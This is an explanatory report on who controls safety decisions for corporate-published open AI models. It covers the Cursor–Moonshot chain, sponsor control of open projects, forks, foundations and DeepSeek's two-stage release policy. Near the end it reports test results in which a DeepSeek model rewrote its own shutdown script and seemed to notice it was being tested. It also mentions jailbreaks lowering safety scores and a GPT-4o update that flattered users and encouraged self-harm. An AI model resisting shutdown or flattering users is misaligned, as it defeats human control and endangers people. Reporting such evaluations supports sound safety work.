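# Who controls safety decisions in corporate-led open AI ecosystems

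## What companies release and who handles it afterwards

In corporate-led open AI, a company (the sponsor) pays to develop an AI model, dataset or software and then publishes it for others to copy and change. Google, DeepSeek and Baidu publish language models this way, NVIDIA publishes models and driving data, and comma.ai publishes software that steers and brakes ordinary cars. Before publication, the sponsor makes nearly every decision that affects safety, from the choice of training data to the tests a model must pass. After publication, others have working copies, and the sponsor shares those decisions with whoever modifies the copies, stores them, builds them into products or regulates their use.

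### What a company can release

The core of a language model is its weights, the numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weight files and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. A company may publish little besides the weights, or it may also publish the code that trained the model, the simpler code that runs it, the datasets behind it and, for driving, a simulator that generates artificial roads and traffic so that engineers can test software without a car. Documentation is usually a model card, which summarises what the model is and how it performs. The journalist 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek undertook in December 2026 to describe each model's architecture, intended uses, known limits and training data in its model cards and technical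 reports, along with a summary of test results and the reasons for releasing the model.

*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components and argues that each has its own range from open to closed. The components include the computing hardware, the people, the system prompts (standing instructions that a product places ahead of each user's message) and the records of how a system performs in operation. A company can therefore publish its model's weights while keeping its records of failures private.

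People often call all of this "open source", a term from software, where source code is what programmers read and edit. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, asks for the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open source licences. Most published models fall short of that, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends calling them "open-weight" instead. Its example is Meta's Llama, which has a restrictive licence and comes with code for running the model but not for training it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language model adoption, also treats "open-weight" as the most precise term, since it covers any downloadable weights whatever the licence.

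*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Models that disclosed their training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022. By 2025 their share was 39%, and open-weight models had overtaken fully open source ones for the first time. Because these percentages count downloads, a few popular models weigh heavily in them, but faults in popular models also reach the most people.

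Withholding training data makes safety work harder for outsiders. They can test and retrain a model using its weights, but they cannot search an undisclosed dataset for harmful material. In a case Nobel and colleagues cite, investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training dataset, which they could search because it was public.

### One model's route from sponsor to user

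In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI-assisted code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Composer 2's development involved every kind of actor in the chain, though one company had two of the roles.

Moonshot, the sponsor, chose how to train Kimi K2.5 and what to publish. After releasing the weights, it could see roughly what any member of the public can see, which is how often people download the files from a host and which other models on that host are tagged as derived from Kimi K2.5. *The ATOM Report* relies on the same two signals. Both are incomplete. Longpre and colleagues had to hire annotators because the platform's metadata often omits a model's ancestry, and a company that keeps its derivative on its own servers, as Cursor does, adds nothing to the count of tagged models.

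Hosts such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope store the files. They know which accounts upload what, and they can set rules, put conditions on access or delete a page, but they cannot see what people do with the files on their own computers after downloading them. Some services also run open models on their own machines for customers. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, points out that such services can monitor use much as application makers can. Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through one of these services, Fireworks AI, under what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

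The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor modified Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in two stages. Cursor first continued the model's training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks many times and training strengthened whatever had earned a high score. Cursor also wrote rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for clumsy use of tools. Because Cursor controlled the rewards, its staff could correct the model when they noticed it leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments. The score on Cursor's in-house benchmark rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing effort, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s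 Kimi Tech*.

Any safety test that Moonshot ran on Kimi K2.5 was thus on different weights from the ones Cursor's customers use. This matters because further training often changes a model's safeguards. In their research survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that even well-meant fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe as published. The model therefore has to be tested again after each modification, and in this case only Cursor and its partners had the modified weights.

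Cursor is also the deployer, the firm that puts the model into a product, so it writes the system prompt and decides which tools the model may use. Composer 2 can edit files, run commands and search the web. Requests go to Cursor's servers, so Cursor can change the model without users having to download anything.

The user at the end of the chain sees an editor and its answers. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn found the model's identifier within hours by inspecting the editor's traffic. Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users pressed it. Until then, a user who wanted to check the underlying model's known weaknesses would not have known which model to look up.

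Cursor's customers get a closed model built from Moonshot's open one. By publishing the weights, Moonshot gave up control of this copy, but most of that control passed to Cursor and very little to the public. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor is now training models from scratch and may stop relying on Moonshot's weights.

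Other chains are longer and looser because they include what Longpre and colleagues describe as a new layer of intermediaries, who compress, retrain or repackage well-known models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that republishes other developers' models in formats suited to personal computers, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. Many people who run a sponsor's model therefore never visit the sponsor's page and may miss warnings posted there. Partnership on AI cites studies suggesting that responsibility can go unclaimed in such a chain, where actors have different incentives and different views of the risks.

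### The same model behind the sponsor's own interface

A company can also keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model only through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. The company then sees every request. It can check who its customers are, filter what goes in and out, close accounts, and replace the model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published a few months later. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw it.

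Central control lets a provider respond faster and more completely once it notices a problem, but it does not guarantee safe use. Partnership on AI notes that people can still get closed models to produce harmful output, and that some providers let customers fine-tune them.

Many sponsors both host a model and publish its weights. DeepSeek runs a website and an API and also publishes weights, and its risk policy of December 3, 2026 assessed the two channels separately. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company's stated reason was that it has less control over use once weights are released, and that the filters on its servers are not included with the files. DeepSeek therefore committed to testing, without those filters, every model it planned to publish. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reports that the policy had disappeared from the company's website by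 December 4, so it is unclear whether the commitment still stands.

Some sponsors publish filters alongside their weights. Meta, for example, released Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests and answers. Such filters help deployers who want them, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for anyone who holds the model to leave them out.

### Why release runs in one direction

A sponsor can open a closed model at any time by uploading the files, but it has no equivalent way to reverse the release. A downloaded copy is complete and works without any connection to the sponsor, so the sponsor cannot disable it remotely. The sponsor also has no full list of the copies, and anyone holding one can upload it again under a new name, compress it, retrain it or merge it with another model. A Meta developer estimated that Llama models and their derivatives had been downloaded 650 million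 times, and that others had retrained and uploaded about 60,000 versions. Taking down the sponsor's own page makes the model harder to find, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce access considerably, but they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies.

A company that publishes a dangerous model therefore cannot undo the mistake, whereas one that withholds a harmless model loses time and goodwill but can still release it later. This is the argument for staged release, in which a sponsor first offers limited access, watches how people use the model, and then decides whether to release the weights. Closed models carry some of the same risk, because a thief who copies the weights takes them out of the owner's control. DeepSeek's policy included protection against model theft for that reason.

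Permanence also has defenders. Because a supplier cannot recall downloaded weights, a firm can build a product on them without fear that the supplier will withdraw or alter them overnight. DeepSeek gave reduced dependence on any single point of failure as one of its reasons for publishing.

### Which open projects companies lead

Some open models have no company in charge. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of organising open language-model projects, based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects.

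| Organisational model | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Single-company-led | Llama (Meta), SmolLM (Hugging Face) | The company's own staff, who have the final say |
| Single research institute | SEA-LION, OLMo, Aquila | The institute, with some influence for funders and partners |
| Several research organisations | OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Grassroots, sponsored by a non-profit | Pythia, Bielik, Aya | A core group employed by or close to the non-profit |
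| Grassroots, sponsored by a company | BigScience Workshop | Volunteer working groups, with strong company influence |

Single-company-led projects are fully corporate-led. Outsiders can send requests and report problems, but the company chooses whether to respond. Company-sponsored grassroots projects are partly corporate-led. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations joined the BigScience Workshop, which produced the language model BLOOM, but only Hugging Face staff dealt with the supercomputer's operators, and Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say. Aya is also hard to place in the table, because its non-profit sponsor was an arm of the startup Cohere.

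The study's 14 projects were chosen for variety and do not include DeepSeek, Google, NVIDIA or Baidu, so the study can identify types of projects but not how common each type is. Its questions were about collaboration in general, so the last column shows who runs a project. That may not be whoever can fix a dangerous copy of its model a year later.

### Four decisions and a bill

Four safety decisions come up over the life of a published model. Releasing it means making the weights, data or code available for download. Restricting it means limiting what recipients may do with them, usually through the licence. Patching it means issuing a changed version to replace a faulty or dangerous one, and withdrawing it means trying to end the availability or lawful use of something already released. In each case, one party may have the right to decide under law, contract or project rules, while another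 has the practical ability to change the copies people use. For example, Moonshot could publish a corrected Kimi K2.5 tomorrow, but Composer 2 would stay as it is until Cursor acted. If the uncorrected fault then harmed someone, a court would have to decide which company, if either, should pay.

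## How a company keeps control of an open project

PyTorch is free software for building and training neural networks, and almost 70% of the machine-learning papers that publish code use it. Anyone may copy and modify it, but until September 2022 Meta decided what went into the official version that everyone else downloaded. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) distinguishes between access rights and control rights in such arrangements. Access rights let people use a technology and build on it. Control rights let their holder decide what happens to it later, in situations that no agreement covered. A sponsor can give everyone access rights and keep all the control rights.

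A company has sponsor control when it can decide what goes into a project's official version, who works on it and on what terms, even if other participants disagree. Similarly, the management researchers Joel West and Siobhán O'Mahony, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Autonomous vs Sponsored Open Source Community*, call a community sponsored when one or more companies control its short-term or long-term activities, and autonomous when its members make decisions independently of their employers.

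Formal authority is the right to decide, and practical control is the ability to make a decision take effect on the copies people use. Meta has formal authority over its Llama models but little practical control. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that Llama's licence is explicitly revocable. Revoking it might worry a firm with a legal department, but it would not delete any copies of the models. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, for a time had practical control without formal authority. Yue and Nagle recount that he steered the language because other developers deferred to him as its creator, and that he only later got a semi-formal title, "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

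The gap between formal and practical control matters when someone finds a dangerous fault. A company with only practical control can release a fix or withhold it, and the project's rules may not give anyone the right to object.

### Watching and having a say

*The Role of Participation Architecture in Growing Sponsored Open Source Communities* (West and O'Mahony, 2008) compares what companies let outsiders do in 12 open source projects that the companies had started. It distinguishes transparency, which lets outsiders watch, from accessibility, which gives them a say, and applies both to production (making the code), governance (making decisions) and intellectual property (rights to the result). The grid below follows West's summary in *Managing sponsored open source communities*, with an ordinary closed product for comparison.

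| Area | Transparency | Accessibility | Closed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Outsiders can read the code and follow the work | Outsiders can change the code directly | One company does all the work |
| Governance | Outsiders can see how the project reaches decisions | Outsiders take part in decisions | The company decides at its own discretion |
| Intellectual property | Outsiders may use the code and see its source | Outsiders may reuse the code in works of their own | The company sells limited rights of use |

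The sponsors offered transparency more readily than accessibility. They had to show their code to attract any interest, but most kept some decisions for themselves. Sponsored projects differed most from autonomous ones in governance, where, with rare exceptions, the sponsor made the final decision. In the few cases where a sponsor gave up more control, the project became autonomous.

Galoppini, in *Open Source Communities*, quotes the paper on the choices a sponsor had about production. The sponsor could publish the code as its programmers worked on it, or only finished versions. It could let outsiders earn the right to change the code by showing skill, and it could let them start subprojects that took the software in new directions. West and O'Mahony warn against judging openness by the technical design, because a single firm can tightly control even code that divides neatly into independent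 modules.

The two researchers attribute these choices to a tension between control and growth. A sponsor spends money on preparing the code, running the site and attracting users, and it wants the project to keep serving its products. But outsiders tend to stay away if they have no influence, so a sponsor that guards its control closely gets fewer contributors. Some sponsors accepted having fewer contributors. Those with the most closed projects said they gained mainly from publicity and cheap distribution, and they could continue the work with their own staff. The MySQL database was one such project. Giuseppe Maxia, who led its community team, conceded in a 2008 exchange with West on Galoppini's site that MySQL had a huge user base and very few outside contributors. West did not object to companies using open source as marketing, as long as they were candid about it.

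Twelve cases are enough to show that the tension exists, but too few to measure how much a given restriction reduces growth. They also predate open-weight models by well over a decade.

### The same grid for an open-weight model

For a typical open-weight release, in which the sponsor keeps the training data, West and O'Mahony's grid fills in as follows.

| Area | Can outsiders watch? | Do outsiders have a say? |
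|---|---|---|
| Production | Barely. They get the finished weights and a description, but cannot follow the training or inspect the data | Not over the sponsor's model, though they can retrain their own copies |
| Governance | In part. Some sponsors publish policies and give reasons for a release, but deliberate in private | No. The sponsor's staff decide |
| Intellectual property | Yes. Anyone may download and run the weights under the licence | Usually. Most licences allow derivatives, some with conditions |

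Such a model comes with broad rights of use, but outsiders have almost no part in producing it. Even MySQL, whose development was largely closed, let users read the source code and see how the database worked. Tan and colleagues similarly compare source code to a blueprint and weights to a finished product. On this basis, they argue that developers make critical safety decisions while choosing data and during pretraining, the long first stage of training, so much of what affects safety is settled before outsiders see the weights.

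Outsiders also have less to offer the sponsor of a model. A programmer who finds a fault in PyTorch can send corrected code for the maintainers to review. Someone who finds that a language model gives dangerous medical advice can send examples, but the sponsor has to do the retraining. (Open driving software such as openpilot, Apollo and Autoware is closer to PyTorch in this respect.) The tension between control and growth is therefore weaker for models. A sponsor of ordinary software may lose useful labour if it shuts outsiders out, but a model's sponsor would receive little labour of that kind anyway. It can let thousands of people build derivatives and still make every decision about its own model itself.

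### Three AI projects under one company each

The best evidence on how sponsors run open AI projects concerns software tools. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examines Meta's PyTorch, Google's rival framework TensorFlow, and Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for downloading and retraining published models. These were the three company-run projects with the most contributors on a list of 184 open AI software projects. The researchers collected every commit (a recorded change to the code) up to September 12, 2022, when Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation, and identified the contributors' employers. They counted two companies as collaborating when their employees changed the same file in the run-up to the same release.

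The researchers also sent 350 invitations to contributors from outside the sponsoring companies and interviewed the ten who accepted. Only two had worked on Hugging Face's Transformers, so the interviews provide much more evidence about Meta and Google than about Hugging Face.

In all three projects, the sponsor's employees made roughly 80% of the commits. They also made up a larger share of the most closely connected contributors than of contributors overall. In 2022, Hugging Face employed 9% of all contributors to Transformers but 38% of that group. For TensorFlow, the figures were 50% and 68%. Commit counts can be misleading, however. Google made 85% of TensorFlow's commits but only 34% of the changes measured in lines of code, and chipmakers such as NVIDIA and Intel contributed substantially.

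The projects differed more in who worked with whom. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, outside companies often changed the same files. In Transformers, they mostly worked with Hugging Face rather than with each other.

The interviews show that some outside contributors had more standing than others. Makers of AI chips held regular private meetings with PyTorch's maintainers because each side needed advance notice of the other's plans. One interviewee, whose team was being delayed by an AMD bug, recalled asking Meta to keep AMD's engineers to their own part of the code. The same person found it hard to join public discussions of chipmakers' proposals, which referred to information that outsiders had not seen. QuanSight, a consultancy that made more contributions to PyTorch than any company except Meta, worked under contract to Meta. An employee said that an onlooker would have taken the two firms'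 programmers for one team. Other contributors fixed bugs that got in the way of their jobs, or contributed because they enjoyed the work.

The amount that outsiders contribute is a poor measure of their influence, because some of these contributors were in effect working for the sponsor and others had access that ordinary users lacked.

Interviewees found the maintainers of PyTorch and Transformers friendly and open to discussion, whereas Google planned TensorFlow internally and dealt with outsiders in a businesslike way. But Hugging Face, which runs Transformers, changed the licence of another of its projects, text-generation-inference, without consulting the community. The new terms restricted commercial use. One interviewee's start-up joined a handful of other companies in forking the project and stopped contributing to Hugging Face's software. In West and O'Mahony's terms, Hugging Face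 had opened production but kept governance to itself, which contributors discovered only when it changed the licence.

### What the control rests on

A company controls an open project most directly by paying its maintainers, the people who review proposed changes and accept or reject them. Meta, Google and Hugging Face employed the maintainers of all three projects. An employer can tell its staff which faults to fix first, or move them to other work. Foster (2024) notes in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* that such a business decision can make a project lose a critical number of maintainers at once.

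Sponsors also shape the procedure for approving changes. In Chromium, the open source core of Google's Chrome browser, at least two reviewers must approve each change, and one of them must be a "code owner". Haese and Peukert (2025), in *Open at the Core*, compare code owners to the senior editors of an academic journal. Everyone, including Google's own employees, must earn the position on merit.

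Meta ran its own products directly on the newest PyTorch code, so the public copy on GitHub mirrored one inside the company. A user of PyTorch's forum, in a thread titled *Still Facebook employees only?*, quoted the project's explanation that only Facebook employees could trigger the final step of accepting a change. According to Yue and Nagle, this was still true in July 2024, almost two years after the project had formally left Meta. If they are right, Meta still controlled this step in practice, though it no longer had any special formal authority over it. PyTorch's written rules, however, describe a hierarchy of maintainers, with a lead who has the final say, and do not tie these posts to an employer. For the code that builds and tests the software, the rules let existing maintainers add a newcomer who has made six accepted changes. Some outsiders may therefore have gained approval powers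 that Yue and Nagle do not mention.

Who may change a project's licence terms depends on copyright. Many sponsors ask outside programmers to sign a contributor licence agreement, a contract that gives the company rights over the code they send in and sometimes the copyright itself. Google and Meta required one for TensorFlow and PyTorch, but Hugging Face did not for Transformers. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026), which catalogues eight years of unwelcome changes to open source projects, argues that companies could change their licences because they had gathered the copyright through these agreements. The database PostgreSQL has thousands of contributors who each keep their own rights, so no company can relicense the whole. The agreements may be less necessary than the paper suggests, since permissive licences such as Chromium's already let a company put other people's code into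 a product with stricter terms. A company that trained a model alone has no outside authors whose consent it would need before changing the terms of its next release.

A company can own a project's name even when the code is open. All three companies in Osborne and colleagues' study owned their project's trademark. Someone who copies TensorFlow gets all of the code but has to rename it, so people who look for TensorFlow will still find Google's version.

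A company that controls an open project also has power over the suppliers of things the project needs to be useful, such as chips, cloud services and tools. Before 2022, Meta could have dropped PyTorch's support for a particular manufacturer's chips, and the manufacturer would have lost whatever it had spent on making the two work together. Economists call this danger hold-up. Competition limits this power. Google sells its own AI chips, but interviewees told Osborne and colleagues that Google worked to make TensorFlow run well on NVIDIA's chips to avoid losing users to PyTorch.

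Smaller companies have used their services more directly to keep control. Mem0 makes open source software that gives AI agents a memory. On April 16, 2026, it released version 3 without support for graph stores, which are databases that record how facts are connected. It also moved its graph dashboards to its own hosted service. According to Dmitrenko, a team that relied on graph stores could stay on version 2, upgrade and do without them, or move to Mem0's platform.

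That case also shows the value of controlling the next version. The old one still worked and its licence had not changed, but a team that stays on an old version has to find and fix later faults itself. For models, control of the next version is probably the sponsor's strongest remaining source of power. Tan and colleagues observe that Meta can stop releasing models, or attach more restrictions to future ones, whenever it likes. The people who built on the last model do not have the data or the training process to make its successor.

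### When users fork

The traditional response to an overbearing sponsor is to fork the project, which means copying all the code and developing it separately. Users can do this without the sponsor's agreement. The threat of a fork may be enough to restrain a company that depends on outside contributors. But a fork needs people who will maintain it for years and employers who will pay them.

Foster compared Elasticsearch (a search engine), Terraform (a tool for setting up cloud computing) and Redis (a fast database). In each case, a company had replaced the software's open source licence with a more restrictive one, and users had forked the software. All three companies complained that others, often large cloud providers, were profiting from their work. Foster counted people who had made at least ten commits to Elasticsearch, or at least five to Terraform or Redis.

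| Original project | Regular outside contributors, year before | After the change | Fork | Who built the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 | 2 in the first year | OpenSearch | Mostly Amazon; 7 regular Amazon contributors and 2 others in the first year |
| Terraform | 2 | 2 in the first year | OpenTofu | 31 people from 11 organisations in the first year, none from Terraform |
| Redis | 12 | 0 in the first six months | Valkey | 29 people from 10 organisations in the first six months, 18 of them from Redis |

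The change made almost no difference to who wrote the code for Elasticsearch and Terraform, because the companies' own employees had always written nearly all of it. But in the year before Redis made the change, 12 regular contributors from other firms made 54% of the commits to Redis, while six Redis employees made 28%. Within six months, all 12 had fallen below Foster's threshold or stopped contributing, and most had begun working on Valkey.

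More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp, Terraform's owner, to reconsider, but 31 people did the regular work on OpenTofu, the fork that followed. Employees of one company, Spacelift, made more than half of the additions and deletions. A project that no businesses depend on might gather as many signatures and still have no fork.

Still, forks gave users an alternative, and two of the companies later added an open source option, Elastic for Elasticsearch in August 2024 and Redis for its database in May 2025. Neither Foster nor Dmitrenko shows that the forks caused these changes. Redis had promised in a 2018 blog post that its database would always keep its open source licence, but it abandoned that licence six years later.

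A language model is easy to copy but hard to fork in this sense. Cursor could retrain Kimi K2.5, but to take over the sponsor's role it would also have to produce later generations of the model. Tan and colleagues describe several obstacles to this. Pretraining occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The training data may be secret or legally risky to share. The separate companies that run a model keep the records of how people use it, which help developers correct its failures. Serving the model to the public also costs money every day.

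Having many volunteers cannot make up for all of this. Tan and colleagues describe how publicly funded European teams built models for Finnish, Norwegian, Italian and other languages, dividing limited computing resources so that no team had enough for a leading model. Some members of Tan's group belong to the Public AI Network and argue for public investment, so they have reason to stress the shortage. A well-funded company such as Cursor can make considerable progress by starting with someone else's weights, but such a fork only replaces one company's control with another's.

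### What a neutral foundation can block

The other standard remedy is to move a project into a non-profit foundation, which holds it on behalf of many companies. Dmitrenko's catalogue of 105 open source projects gives some idea of how well this works. It covers 2018 to May 2026 and includes mostly databases and similar infrastructure, along with some AI tools. Dmitrenko recorded an adverse event whenever a sponsor switched to a licence that was not open source, moved features into a paid product, or otherwise reduced the free version. Twenty-five projects (24%) had at least one such event.

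Of the 50 venture-funded projects that a single company controlled, 23 (46%) had an adverse event. Of the 40 foundation projects without venture funding, 1 (2.5%) did. None of the 43 foundation projects, with or without venture funding, switched to a non-open-source licence.

The projects in that comparison differ in both governance and funding. Dmitrenko's totals imply that about 11 single-company projects had no venture funding, and that none of them had an adverse event. Investors' demands may therefore matter as much as the lack of a foundation. This is relevant to sponsors like Google and NVIDIA, which do not depend on venture capital. One of Osborne and colleagues' interviewees similarly thought that start-ups were more likely than industry giants to change a licence because they had to earn money from the project itself. However, the numbers are small and the sample is not random.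 Dmitrenko also acknowledges that venture capital could have gone to projects that would have changed course anyway.

A foundation's strength comes from its claim to a project's trademark, as a dispute over the messaging software NATS shows. Synadia, the company behind NATS, had donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. In April 2025 Synadia tried to take it back and put it under a more restrictive licence. Under the foundation's charter, a company that donates a project also hands over its trademark, so Synadia could not keep the name if it left. The parties settled on May 1, with the core of NATS keeping its open source licence and Synadia remaining free to sell a separate enterprise product on other terms.

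Buoyant, a venture-backed company and another member of the same foundation, got around the obstacle without changing the licence. It employs all the core maintainers of Linkerd, software that manages traffic between the parts of a large application. In February 2024 Buoyant announced that the open source project would stop publishing stable releases, the finished versions that organisations install, and that these would come only with its commercial edition. Anyone could still read and copy the source code, and Buoyant had broken none of the foundation's rules. But an organisation that wanted a dependable version now had to pay Buoyant or prepare one itself.

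The foundation had formal authority over the Linkerd name, but Buoyant controlled in practice what users could install. That practical control often matters more for safety, because people's protection depends on the version they run. Dmitrenko found only three foundation projects with a single venture-backed company in charge (the others were Delta Lake and Milvus), so the Linkerd case doesn't show how often this happens. However, Osborne and colleagues cite older research that found a similar pattern at Eclipse, where IBM continued to dominate the projects long after it had set up a foundation for them.

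PyTorch shows what can change when a company transfers a project to a foundation whose new members have a stake in it. In September 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, and NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Meta on the board. Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 to see who responded to the move. The code was open before and after, so they attribute any effect to the change in control rather than to a change in access.

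Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed up. All of the increase came from chipmakers, while firms that only used PyTorch contributed no more than before. This fits the idea of hold-up, because a chipmaker depends on the official version continuing to support its chips, whereas a user can keep using open code even after falling out with the sponsor. Meta's own participation rose at first and then dropped sharply, so the total number of contributors grew only a little. A sponsor that shares control has less reason to pay for the work, so a project could end up with fairer governance but fewer people fixing faults.

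The causal claim depends on the announcement having surprised outsiders, but some already knew of the plan. Meta and the Linux Foundation had been in talks for over two years and had approached some companies by the spring of 2022. Yue and Nagle allow for this, and they got a similar result for chipmakers when they used contributors to Google's TensorFlow as a comparison. Meta also gave up only some control, since the board deals with business matters and the same people continued to lead the technical work.

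### When another company joins

Outside developers can keep contributing to an open project even when large companies dominate it. In December 2018, Microsoft announced that it would rebuild its Edge browser on Google's Chromium, replacing its own browser technology. Haese and Peukert found that contributions from developers outside both companies rose by 6%, despite fears that volunteers would leave a project in which two large companies were doing the work. The number of people reporting security flaws in Edge rose by 271%, partly because Microsoft had started paying for such reports. Every browser built on Chromium can benefit from what the reporters find.

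The pattern may extend to AI. Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open source AI projects on GitHub and found that outside contributions increased after a new company began contributing. In a later article for ProMarket, they add that the increase lasted through the following year and appeared in both company-led and community-led projects. Companies may prefer to join projects that are already growing, which would explain part of the increase. The study also covers projects in which people contribute code, so it provides little evidence about open-weight models.

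Chromium's leadership did not change as more contributors joined. Microsoft's engineers had to give up most of the features they had developed for the old Edge. When the Linux Foundation later launched a fund for Chromium-based browsers, with support from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Opera, existing Chromium projects kept their structure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft, Google, and Meta work together once again*. Haese and Peukert warn that a shared core of this kind can become a chokepoint, where a change in one sponsor's priorities affects every product built on it.

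Microsoft kept control of its own releases after it switched Edge to Chromium, and sped them up from one every 203 days to one every 53. Google's reviewers can approve a security fix for Chromium, but Edge users get it only when Microsoft sends out an update.

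## Who decides whether the weights are released

Until a company publishes a model's weights, only the company and its chosen partners have copies, so nobody can release them without the company's consent unless they steal them. The company has both the formal authority to decide on release and the practical control to carry out its decision, within any limits its government sets. It can keep testing the model, retrain it, offer it only through a website, or abandon it. It loses most of these options once the weights are public, so release is the safety decision it controls most.

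The people at a company who test a model may disagree with those who want to launch it, so it matters who makes the final decision. DeepSeek set this out in some detail in its policy of December 3, 2026, reportedly the first in China written specifically for publishing weights.

### Two approvals at DeepSeek

Under the 12-page policy, DeepSeek approves a model once for its website and API, and again for download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) stresses that approval for the website and API does not automatically qualify a model for download. DeepSeek has committed to running the download tests without its server filters. The tests cover four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction.

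An outside evaluation from the week before suggests how much those filters matter. DeepSeek had commissioned the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a set of tests of its flagship open-weight model, from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review or alter the findings. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reports that, in cases testing for resistance to shutdown, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without filters and 12% with them. When testers adapted jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training) to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so these rates may not match its behaviour in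 ordinary use. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a similar weakness a month earlier.

DeepSeek's policy then sorts each candidate model into one of three levels by comparing it with the strongest model that anyone can download at the time and with the leading closed models.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
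|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigation measures, testing without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

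DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with middling scores overall could be rated L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else, and the cyberattack rating alone would be enough to withhold the weights.

A red line marks an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. To judge how close a model comes to a red line, DeepSeek's assessors consider where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and the safety margin is the distance between the residual risk and the red line.

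DeepSeek did not set a number for the margin. Its experts judge whether the margin is wide enough and record their reasoning internally, and the company did not commit to publishing the full analysis. The model card would include a summary of the results and a statement that DeepSeek had evaluated the model. Outsiders could check that DeepSeek had made this statement, but they would have to trust the company's judgment about the margin.

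A comparison with rival models can also miss faults that have little to do with ability. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. That would probably make the model L1, which doesn't require the committee's approval, even though the unfiltered version tampered with its shutdown script in two cases out of five. DeepSeek's tests examine what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do, but the levels are based on ability.

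### The committee

刘 reports that DeepSeek may not release any weights at L2 or above without the consent of its AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. According to 观察者网, it also oversees how the company applies the policy, considers major revisions, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek postpones the release and adjusts the model.

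DeepSeek also promised to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of the teams that release them, which should protect the test results from pressure to meet launch dates. The committee that weighs those results is less independent, since it includes managers and product staff, and all its regular members come from within the company.

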